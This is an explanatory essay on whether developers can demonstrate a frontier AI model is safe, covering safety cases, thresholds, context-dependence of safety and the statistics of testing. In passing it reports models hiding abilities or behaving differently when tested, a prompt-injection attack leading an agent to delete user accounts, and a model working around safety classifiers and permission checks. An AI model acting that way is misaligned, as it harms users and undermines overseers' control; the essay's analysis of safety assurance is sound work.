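# Whether anyone can currently demonstrate that a frontier AI model is safe

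## What is being asked when a developer must show that its model is safe?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build these models, and they have mostly decided for themselves when a model was ready for release. Since about 2023, some researchers and campaigners have asked governments to impose an affirmative safety duty, which would require a developer to show that the risk from a model is acceptable before training or releasing it. Supporters point to medicines and nuclear power, where companies already have to satisfy a regulator before going ahead.

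A common complaint against the duty is that nobody could comply with it. This is the feasibility objection, and it runs as follows.

1. The law forbids a developer to train or release a frontier model until the developer has demonstrated that the model is safe.
2. No developer can now give that demonstration for any frontier model.
3. So no developer may train or release a frontier model.

People who make the objection usually add that a rule with this effect is a moratorium and that its supporters should call it one.

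The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. The claim about what developers can do is the harder one to assess. It depends on whether a general-purpose model can be safe in itself, whether anyone can prove that a model will not cause harm, what tests and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) can show, and how well developers' existing safety arguments have held up. The word "now" matters too, because a legal requirement might lead to the development of the missing methods. Earlier laws that required proof before the science could provide it are evidence on that point. The claim about the law is easier to change, since a legislature could limit the duty to certain harms or require only a comparison with existing models. A supporter of the requirement may also accept the whole argument and deny that causing a halt is a flaw.

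### Who carries the burden, and for which harms

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2023 some developers and testers favoured voluntary "responsible scaling policies", under which a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and decides on precautions based on the results. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, a set of proposals for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK, objected that such policies presume a model safe until an auditor finds danger. Who carries the burden matters mainly when testers find no danger but cannot tell whether they missed it. The developer can then release the model if others must prove it dangerous, but not if the developer must prove it safe.

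A developer has to address two kinds of harm. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon. The other is harm by a model that acts against its developers' intent, for instance by breaking into the company's servers or copying itself to outside computers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts both, and mixtures of the two, as ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe. To rule out misuse, a developer has to estimate who the likely attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they are, while to rule out a model's own misbehaviour, it has to allow for the possibility that a sufficiently advanced model will conceal its abilities during the test.

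### Thresholds and evidence

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for applying this duty. Regulators would list the categories of risk and set a threshold for each, meaning a level of probability and severity above which an activity may not go ahead. The developer would then have to show that its activities keep every risk below its threshold. The paper gives purely illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 each for AI-enabled biological weapons that lead to a major global security risk and for AI systems that escape human control. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

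Neither paper specifies what activity or period its figures cover, which matters because a limit of 1 in 100,000 on everything the industry does in a decade is far tighter than the same limit on one model for one year. The nuclear rule both papers borrow shows how easily such a number loses its meaning. Miotti reports it as a requirement that a reactor have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 0.1% is a share of certain other risks Americans already face, which is a different quantity.

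Sample figures from other papers differ just as widely. Clymer and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1% on the chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, over the period a system is in use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The two limits differ by a factor of ten thousand for roughly comparable harms, without adjusting for the different periods. A developer that could meet the first might have no hope of meeting the second, and risks as low as 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million are very hard to verify by testing alone.

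As for what the developer would bring to the regulator, Wasil and colleagues describe three sorts of technical evidence:

- **Behavioural evidence** comes from a model's outputs. It includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice helps to train a model and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or learned to please the novice.
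- **Evidence about internals**, which the authors call cognitive, comes from looking inside the model. In one proposed test, developers receive a set of models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, some of them trained to ignore instructions when the evaluator seems inattentive. The developers have to pick those out with interpretability tools alone.
- **Developmental evidence** comes from how the developer built the system. The ideal is a training method or architecture with a mathematical guarantee attached.

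According to the paper, models in 2024 remained highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and research on reading neural activations had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. It added that formal guarantees for frontier systems were few and that researchers had yet to discover a safe-by-design method. The paper argues for the duty, but these findings give considerable support to the objection's second premise.

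Wasil and colleagues add operational evidence, meaning evidence about a developer's information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency. This evidence is easier to get. Experts working with the International Atomic Energy Agency already assess safety culture at nuclear plants through site visits, interviews and surveys, and an AI regulator could copy the method. However, this evidence is about the company, and a careful company can still have a model that nobody understands.

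Miotti conceded the point more bluntly: "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety." He called this concerning and concluded that companies might have to find new methods. One of his examples of what a company might show is that it knows every fact its model knows, which is far out of reach. Another is that breaking the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, which one can at least try to measure. He also asked for an outright moratorium on training above a certain amount of computing power and meant the duty to show safety for a band of models below that line, so the duty was supposed to do something that the moratorium did not. A later paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), likewise ties the duty to explicit thresholds and describes phased releases, not a halt, as the expected result.

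### Safety cases and the arguments inside them

The usual way to show that a model is safe is a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. It has four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for example that a risk lies below a threshold. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model and for how long. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise. A list of tests passed or good practices followed is not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they make the outcome acceptable.

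Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence on whether they are. They add that critics think safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review.

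Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI safety case could use into four types and illustrate them by asking why a robber would not steal a diamond.

In an **inability argument**, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. To support this, a red team lists the ways in which someone might use the model to do serious harm, or in which the model might do it unaided. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks" that any model capable of those harms ought to manage, and trains the model specifically to perform them. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not cause the harms either. The inference holds only if the training would have brought out a hidden ability, the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and the model gains no new abilities after release. To allow for new abilities,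 developers show a margin of safety, meaning that the model also fails at much easier versions of the tasks.

In a **safeguards argument** (Clymer and colleagues say "control"), the developer accepts that the model may well be able to do harm but argues that monitoring, isolation or other measures prevent it. This requires that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a copy without the safeguards.

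In a **trustworthiness argument**, the developer claims that the model reliably behaves as intended, even when it could cause harm and nothing would stop it. This is hard to show because conditions after release differ from those in testing, and a rare input might trigger behaviour that testers never saw. A model might also behave well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

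In a **deference argument**, the developer relies on the judgment of another AI system that has earned trust as an adviser. Clymer and colleagues regarded the AI systems of 2024 as nowhere near credible enough for this.

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved. In March 2024 they judged that evaluations strongly suggested that the models of the day could not develop biological weapons on their own or survive unaided on the internet, so developers could at least make an inability argument for those models. But they rated arguments from capability tests weak on "scalability", because a system able to do half of all economically valuable mental work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities as well. None of their sixteen worked examples got full marks on all three of practicality, strength and scalability. Buhl and colleagues similarly wrote later that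 year that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Whether the objection's second premise is true therefore depends on the model, and the premise becomes stronger as capabilities advance.

### The exchange of 2023

A short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, already contained most of this dispute. *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post that also circulated as *Shifting the burden of proof*, responded to people who said that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, a group that tested models, found nothing wrong with it. The post argued that this was dangerous because the possible loss, humanity's permanent disempowerment, was much larger than the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. It added that tests might never become good enough to catch nearly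 all the risks, and that independent auditors would have less money, expertise and access than the developers they were checking. It proposed following the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes a drug company do the research, report the risks and wait for approval.

In a footnote, the author asked what evidence would let someone claim "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a model is safe, and did not think anyone had a concrete answer yet. One candidate was a full or nearly full understanding of how a model reaches its decisions. The author wanted to err on the side of caution until companies had tests that could prove safety.

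A commenter replied that anyone who wanted AI development banned should say so. The author answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban, and asked which part of the proposal amounted to one. The commenter said the most obvious reading of the proposal was that "all AI development is banned", because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The requirement would make sense, the commenter argued, if people already understood that some types of model were safe and wanted developers to stick to those. The commenter then asked whether any existing system met the standard.

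The commenter then considered what would happen if regulators did not take the words literally. They might accept a six-thousand-page submission that only a large company with a compliance department could produce, or they might ask for proof of something narrow, such as that a model will never output a racial slur. Neither would necessarily have much to do with safety. This argument is better than the feasibility objection alone, because it also covers regulators who relax the requirement. A strict reading would block every model, but regulators who read it loosely may approve any model that comes with the right paperwork.

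Another participant suggested the term "burden of evidence", and guessed that in practice a developer would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red-teaming and found no problems. That would be feasible, but it is uncomfortably close to the arrangement the post set out to replace, except that the developer would look for problems instead of the auditor.

### Four things that "show" can mean

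Part of the disagreement on LessWrong was about the meaning of "proof". In the strictest sense, a proof rules out every possible failure. The critical essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) interprets the demand in roughly this way when it objects that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never be used for harm. That is true, and a law requiring such a guarantee would ban even pens. Advocates of the duty seldom ask for this guarantee. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which places the burden of proof on developers for a system's whole lifetime, acknowledges that 100% proof is unlikely in some domains.

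Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal trials, can be met while fanciful doubts remain, but not serious ones. The 2023 post used this standard, and its author agreed that nobody knew what would meet it, so the objection's premise needed almost no argument there.

Reasonable assurance is an auditor's term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Auditors can offer it because their profession largely agrees on which checks are sufficient. Buhl and colleagues described the methods for frontier AI safety cases as early-stage, with best practices not yet established, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do to provide reasonable assurance.

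The least demanding standard is a reasoned case that the model is safe. A developer can always write one, so under this standard the second premise has to change from the claim that nobody can submit a safety case to the claim that no case now available should convince a competent reviewer. Whether that is true depends on the evidence for each model.

The threshold sets how much risk is acceptable, while the standard of proof sets how sure a regulator must be that the risk is below that threshold. Low thresholds are harder to meet than they look, because a small doubt about the analysis can put the estimated risk over the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000, and a developer is 99% confident in an analysis that puts the risk at that level. If the developer allows a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100, its overall estimate is about 1 in 9,100. That is eleven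 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the analysis. A law that requires only a reasoned case that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 can therefore be harder to satisfy than one that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a risk is below 1%. Some draft laws have set neither the threshold nor the standard. Clymer and colleagues cite a 2024 Californian bill that called for a "positive safety determination", and complain that such requirements are too vague for a developer to know what to prove.

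## Is safety a property that a general-purpose model can have?

Some researchers hold that safety is a property of how a model is used in a particular setting, and a general-purpose model has no particular use or setting. If they are right, nobody could ever prove that such a model is safe, however good the tests became. The feasibility objection would then hold permanently, even against a law that fixed both the threshold and the standard of proof.

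### The argument from context

The clearest statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their first example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that a language model could use public information to write a persuasive email to a particular person. But the email itself is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

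They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering work. Even a perfectly truthful model would be useful for disinformation, because an attacker could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts did fifty times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

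Narayanan and Kapoor compare a general-purpose model to a computer, as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* had done the year before. A computer has no information about its owner's purposes. Society relies on defences at the places where fraud happens, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, and does not expect the computer's manufacturer to prevent fraud. They want most defences against AI misuse to be in the same places.

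The suggestion that models add little to what is online is now hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In it, the company judges that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The claim about missing information has held up better. Anthropic reports that its cybersecurity classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges with the model, will continue to block some harmless requests, a drawback that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

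A company that hosts a model can see some of the information the model lacks, because it can look at everything an account has asked over weeks. The essay describes this kind of detection as far easier than building safety into the model. The argument is therefore weaker against the whole service than against a model judging one request at a time. The essay also limits the argument mainly to misuse and says it applies less strongly to accidents and similar failures. The argument has little bearing on a model that acts against its developers' intent, because no outsider is hiding a purpose from the model.

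### Harms that do sit in the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the place of use. He thought blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. His claim is about where to put safeguards, and it doesn't establish that anyone can certify a model as safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some of it, since they also allow exceptions, so the useful question is which harms call for intervening on the model.

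*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that refusal works when the harm lies entirely in a model's output, because withholding the output prevents the harm. Sexual images of children are one example. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat these images, along with memorised copyrighted text, as exceptions to their claim that safety is not a property of models.

They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception too. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person shown has consented, which meant the example supported their argument. They added that many developers sensibly refuse to generate any nude images, because users lose much less from that than they would from a ban on emails. O'Keefe's reply therefore also covers some harms that a model cannot recognise, provided that users lose little from a blanket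 refusal.

Safety can also be a property of a model when the model is unable to cause the harm in question. A pocket calculator will not write phishing emails, whatever its owner intends. No such claim is available for Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, which need only the ordinary skills of a language model. Where a harm takes rare knowledge or skill, a developer can sometimes make an inability argument, which covers every realistic setting and so does not need to specify one.

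A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data. According to Christ Church, Oxford, the model resisted further training on up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and viral vectors, and the method was over ten times more effective than the previous best. This safety measure is as much a property of the model as any could be. However, a user can still paste a paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool that finds one, so a claim that the filtered model is safe would have to specify what else the model can read.

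### Does safety need a standard of failure?

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, objected to the word "safe" on different grounds in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023). Engineers verify a system by checking it against requirements, which makes sense only if the system could fail to meet them. A metal rod is rated for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures, so a tester can find that it passes for one application and fails for another. Language models had no such specification. Testers looked for known ways a model could go wrong, but they had no criteria for which results counted as failing or where people must not use the model. Manheim concluded that until a standard existed, checking a model's safety was meaningless, and that a model released without one was unsafe.

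A commenter argued that a car fitted with the same rod is equally safe whether or not a safety standard is in force. Fitting the rod without a standard would be foolish only because the mechanic would not know whether it was safe. Another commenter observed that there is no safety standard for grizzly bears either, yet people still talk sensibly about when a bear is dangerous. The same commenter said that almost everyone would, without further specification, call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth over ten years. A third thought that tests without a standard were still evidence. If skilled testers try and fail to make GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, do something dangerous, their failure makes it more likely that this is hard to do.

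Manheim agreed that some things are safe despite our ignorance, and offered a longer title for his post. Paraphrased, it was that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what would count as unsafe in that respect. He accepted that this description of failure could be informal, as long as it was concrete. The 99% example meets that standard, but "nobody has convinced me that it will hurt anyone" does not.

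The commenters seem right that a model can be safe even if nobody has said what would count as failure, but Manheim seems right that a claim of safety has to say so. For an affirmative safety duty, the claim matters more. A developer that has not said what would count as failure has nothing to show an inspector, just as the maker of an untested rod has nothing to show, even though the rod may hold. Manheim's condition is fairly easy to meet, since it takes only a description of the harm. One commenter in the same discussion maintained that, exotic cases aside, there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications. Yet this commenter also thought outside testers had shown that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerous. That is a safety claim about a model, because it specifies a kind of failure and covers every ordinary application.

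### Upstream and downstream

When a system's safety depends on where it is used, engineers in older industries assess it there. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this traditional approach downstream safety. Upstream safety is the assessment of a general model's capabilities and controls, mostly without regard to any application. Frontier developers do this when they test whether a model can help with bioweapons or escape human control.

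Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply and take great care over its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are likely to be maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who knew only the robot's design could not tell which safeguards it needed.

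Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing its final use. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for simple parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit at each wheel, only at the rear, or on the rear axle and at each front wheel. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one car. A general-purpose model can be deployed in far more ways than a motor, and its developer cannot list them all.

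The paper proposes a modular safety case. The developer's argument about the general model would support a separate argument about each system built on it, and the regulator for, say, shipping would judge the systems that ships use. This is a sensible division of work when a company builds a product on top of a model. It is less useful for a chatbot that the public uses directly, because there is no shipbuilder or hospital in between, and the developer must also make the safety case for the chatbot if anyone is to make it.

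Others have tried to describe the setting in which a safety claim applies. In self-driving cars, the *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds and weather that a car can handle. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends the term to general-purpose models and criticizes most audits for examining general properties regardless of where the system will operate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machinery, says that intrinsic safety is technically a long way off for general-purpose models and is difficult even to specify for many open-ended tasks.

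### A definition with slots

These arguments suggest a form of words that a developer could defend and a regulator could check:

A model running with safeguards and tools S and open to users U is safe with respect to harm H over period T if the probability that it causes H in that period is below threshold p.

In symbols, P(H during T | S, U) < p. A release with a constant risk of 1 in 5,000 a year meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 over one year. Over ten years, its risk is about 1 in 500, which exceeds the limit.

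Developers do not always specify which system and which uses a safety claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own. The company's paper did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. It said the case applied to "internal deployment" without giving full details of which teams would use the model, or for what. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a safety case also record how the system can change over the period the case covers, which matters for a product that its developer updates every few weeks.

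Anthropic's September 2026 release is a useful test because the company offers the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is public and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Neither is an open-weight release, so the middle column below is hypothetical. The threshold is the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues suggested.

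| Slot | Interface with safeguards | Open weights | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A novice makes a known weapon and kills thousands | The same | The same, and also damage from actions that the user never authorised |
| Safeguards and tools | Classifiers and account monitoring | Only what is in the weights | Interface safeguards, plus limits on what the agent can reach |
| Users | The public | Anyone, including people who retrain the model | The public, plus anyone who can plant text for the agent to read |
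| Period | Until the developer changes or withdraws the model | No end, because nobody can recall the copies | As long as the agent keeps its access |
| Threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 for a catastrophe, and a separate limit for lesser damage |
| Argument available | Safeguards | None for this harm | Safeguards, resting largely on permissions |

Anthropic has judged that the model can help, so for access through the interface it has to argue that its safeguards stop the help from reaching the wrong people. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how often the classifiers miss something and how many determined attackers try. For Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, it depends more on how well Anthropic vets its users. Both arguments are possible in principle, and both are about things outside the weights.

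**With open weights**, the claim that safety is not a property of the model loses its support. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains that an attacker can take an open model out of any software wrapper and train it further, so safeguards have to be in the weights themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to look outside the model still makes sense for society, which can control laboratory supplies, but the developer can no longer rely on safeguards there. The developer therefore has to ask whether the model itself is safe, and has no good answer if the model can help a novice make a weapon.

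A weaker model can give a different result. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it trained the model as an attacker might, and its safety advisers concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewarded the model for success at biological tasks while it could browse the web, and at hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was also below "High". METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. This is an inability argument, and if it is sound, it holds for every user and every wrapper. It is weaker over an unlimited period, because attackers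 will have better training methods later.

When a model has tools, the weapon claim changes little, but a second kind of harm becomes important. Li and Zhao describe a model that a developer had trained to reject instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. It rejected over 90% of such attacks on a standard test. The developer then gave it a tool for deleting user accounts, and a planted message asked it to demonstrate the deletion feature "as part of QA testing". The original model refused, while the one with the extra training deleted accounts in 78% of such attacks. The deletion command is harmless to read, but running it does harm when the authority the action uses, auth(*a*), exceeds the authority the user granted, *A*. The action is within bounds only if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, and the model often does not have access to *A*.

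Other experiments suggest that good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what five models refused in chat with what they did when they could call tools. In some cases, the two differed for as many as 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the violation rate rose from 0% for a chatbot to as much as 85% once it had tools.

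Li and Zhao's own example does not support their conclusion that developers cannot build this kind of safety into a model's weights. The original model refused to delete the account, so something in its weights was helping. A developer can also tell the model in writing what the user has authorised. Their proposal for a separate program that holds the list of permissions and checks each action against it is more convincing, because an inspector can verify such a program far more easily than a model's good judgment.

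In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement of the previous pair, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because both used the same underlying model. That is plausible for a model's tendencies, but the damage they cause depends on what the agent can access. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic caught cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or fewer than 100 per million. A hundred such cases might do no damage in a sealed test environment, but even one could be unacceptable if the agent had access to a bank's payment system.

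The verdict can be the same for different forms of release. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a *new* weapon. If that is true even when someone hostile retrains the model and gives it good tools, it is true for all three columns, and the other slots hardly matter.

### How much of the objection remains

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out certifying a model simply as "safe", but not making a fully specified claim about its safety. A legislature can write a duty around such claims by naming the harms. The feasibility objection then has to rest on evidence for each harm and release. The objection looks correct today for some entries in the table, such as helping a novice with a known weapon after an open release. For others, whether it holds depends on how well anyone can measure safeguards and hidden abilities.

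Filling in the slots also replaces the single claim that a model is safe with many claims to demonstrate. Five harms, three forms of release and two groups of users make thirty claims, and an update to the model may reopen any of them. People draw up the list of harms, and a general-purpose model may cause one that nobody thought to include. This definition therefore cannot give a regulator protection from unforeseen harms, however carefully the developer completes it.

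## Can anyone prove that a model will not cause harm?

Even a fully specified claim about a model's safety is a claim that something will not happen. Some negative claims can be proved, despite the common objection that nobody can prove a negative. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and anyone can prove that there is no elephant in a small room by looking. A negative is hard to prove when there are too many places to look and no theory that covers them all. Both problems apply to the claim "This model will not help anyone make a weapon in the next year", because users can type almost anything and no theory covers every case.

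Safety engineers try to show that the probability of an accident is below some number, and rarely try to prove that an accident is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flying hour, or one per billion hours. They thought this requirement reasonable, although it still allows some failures. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it leaves about a one in ten chance that a single critical system will have at least one such failure, and an airliner has many such systems. The definition of safety in the previous section does not require proof that nothing will go wrong either, so the question is how low a probability of harm a developer can demonstrate.

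### The rule of three

If a developer runs a model on *n* prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could be.

1. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
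3. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing a clean run. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 300 patients can claim only that the death rate is probably below 1%.

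Wasil and colleagues gave 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for the worst AI risks. To show a failure rate that low, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the developer needs about 600,000 trials with no detected failures. A chatbot developer can run this many trials by giving short prompts to thousands of copies at once, so the number of trials needed does not rule out a claim at this level.

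It is hard to show that a model will not cause harm because of the scale of use. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. By the same reasoning, a billion tests without a failure give roughly an even chance of a billion uses without one, so the testing has to be about as large as the use it is meant to cover.

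The 95% figure means that a model exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty, so if twenty developers had such models, one would pass by luck on average. It does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe. To say how likely that is, the developer needs a prior, an estimate of the failure rate made before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can distort later calculations. For example, the bound after 100 trials without a failure is 3%, and multiplying it by a billion uses gives 30 million failures, which nobody has any reason to expect. "It is better to be candid than conservative", the paper advises, which means using whatever is already known and reporting the remaining uncertainty in full. However, it is hard to say what is already known about a new AI model.

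### From failures to catastrophes

A failure in a test is usually a reply that the model should have refused to give, or an action that it should not have taken. Most failures do no great harm. To get from the failure rate to the chance of a catastrophe, one also needs *q*, the chance that a given failure leads to one. If failures lead to catastrophes independently of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *N* uses is

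1 − (1 − *pq*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−*Npq*).

With 10,000 expected failures and a *q* (the chance that a failure causes a catastrophe) of 1 in 10 million, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the limit that Clymer and colleagues suggested. With a *q* of 1 in 10,000, it is 63%. The test results are the same in both cases because they don't measure *q*, which depends on who received the bad answer, what else that person had and whether anyone noticed. A developer could avoid estimating *q* by assuming that every failure is a catastrophe. Keeping the risk below 1 in 1,000 over a billion uses would then require a failure rate below 1 in a trillion, and showing that would take about three trillion trials without a failure.

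The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, which they may not be. A developer might reach 300,000 trials by running 3,000 prompts 100 times each. If the model tends to fail on a given prompt either always or never, those runs are closer to 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

Testing also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that testers could not use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment put on software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. People keep finding new uses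 for general-purpose models, so today's prompts may be a poor guide to next year's. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, in which case the tests are not a sample of its ordinary behaviour.

Deliberate attackers are a bigger problem for this calculation than any of the above. Suppose that one strange phrase makes a model drop its refusals, and that ordinary users would type it once in ten billion prompts. A test with 300,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it will use it every time and may post it online, so the failure rate for people who have read the post is close to 100%. No single value of *p* describes this model. A developer can hire testers to look for such phrases, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) points out that an adversary might be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.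 The developer can measure effort, such as how many hours skilled people needed to break the safeguards. That is useful, but turning it into a probability of harm requires a guess about how many attackers will try and how hard.

When testers find a failure, the developer will usually fix it, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount. The only apparent way to become confident in a repair, they write, is to run the program for a long time without a failure that the repair caused. If a developer retrains a model after 299,999 clean trials and one failure, those trials therefore don't count as trials of the new model.

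### Aircraft and cars

Engineers in other fields have known about this limit for decades. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked how long it would take to test a flight system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but budgets rarely covered more than ten copies.

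Software engineers hoped to do better by finding and fixing bugs and then extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. For one of them, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In their example, testers of a command and control system had to run it about twelve times as long to make it less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

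*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

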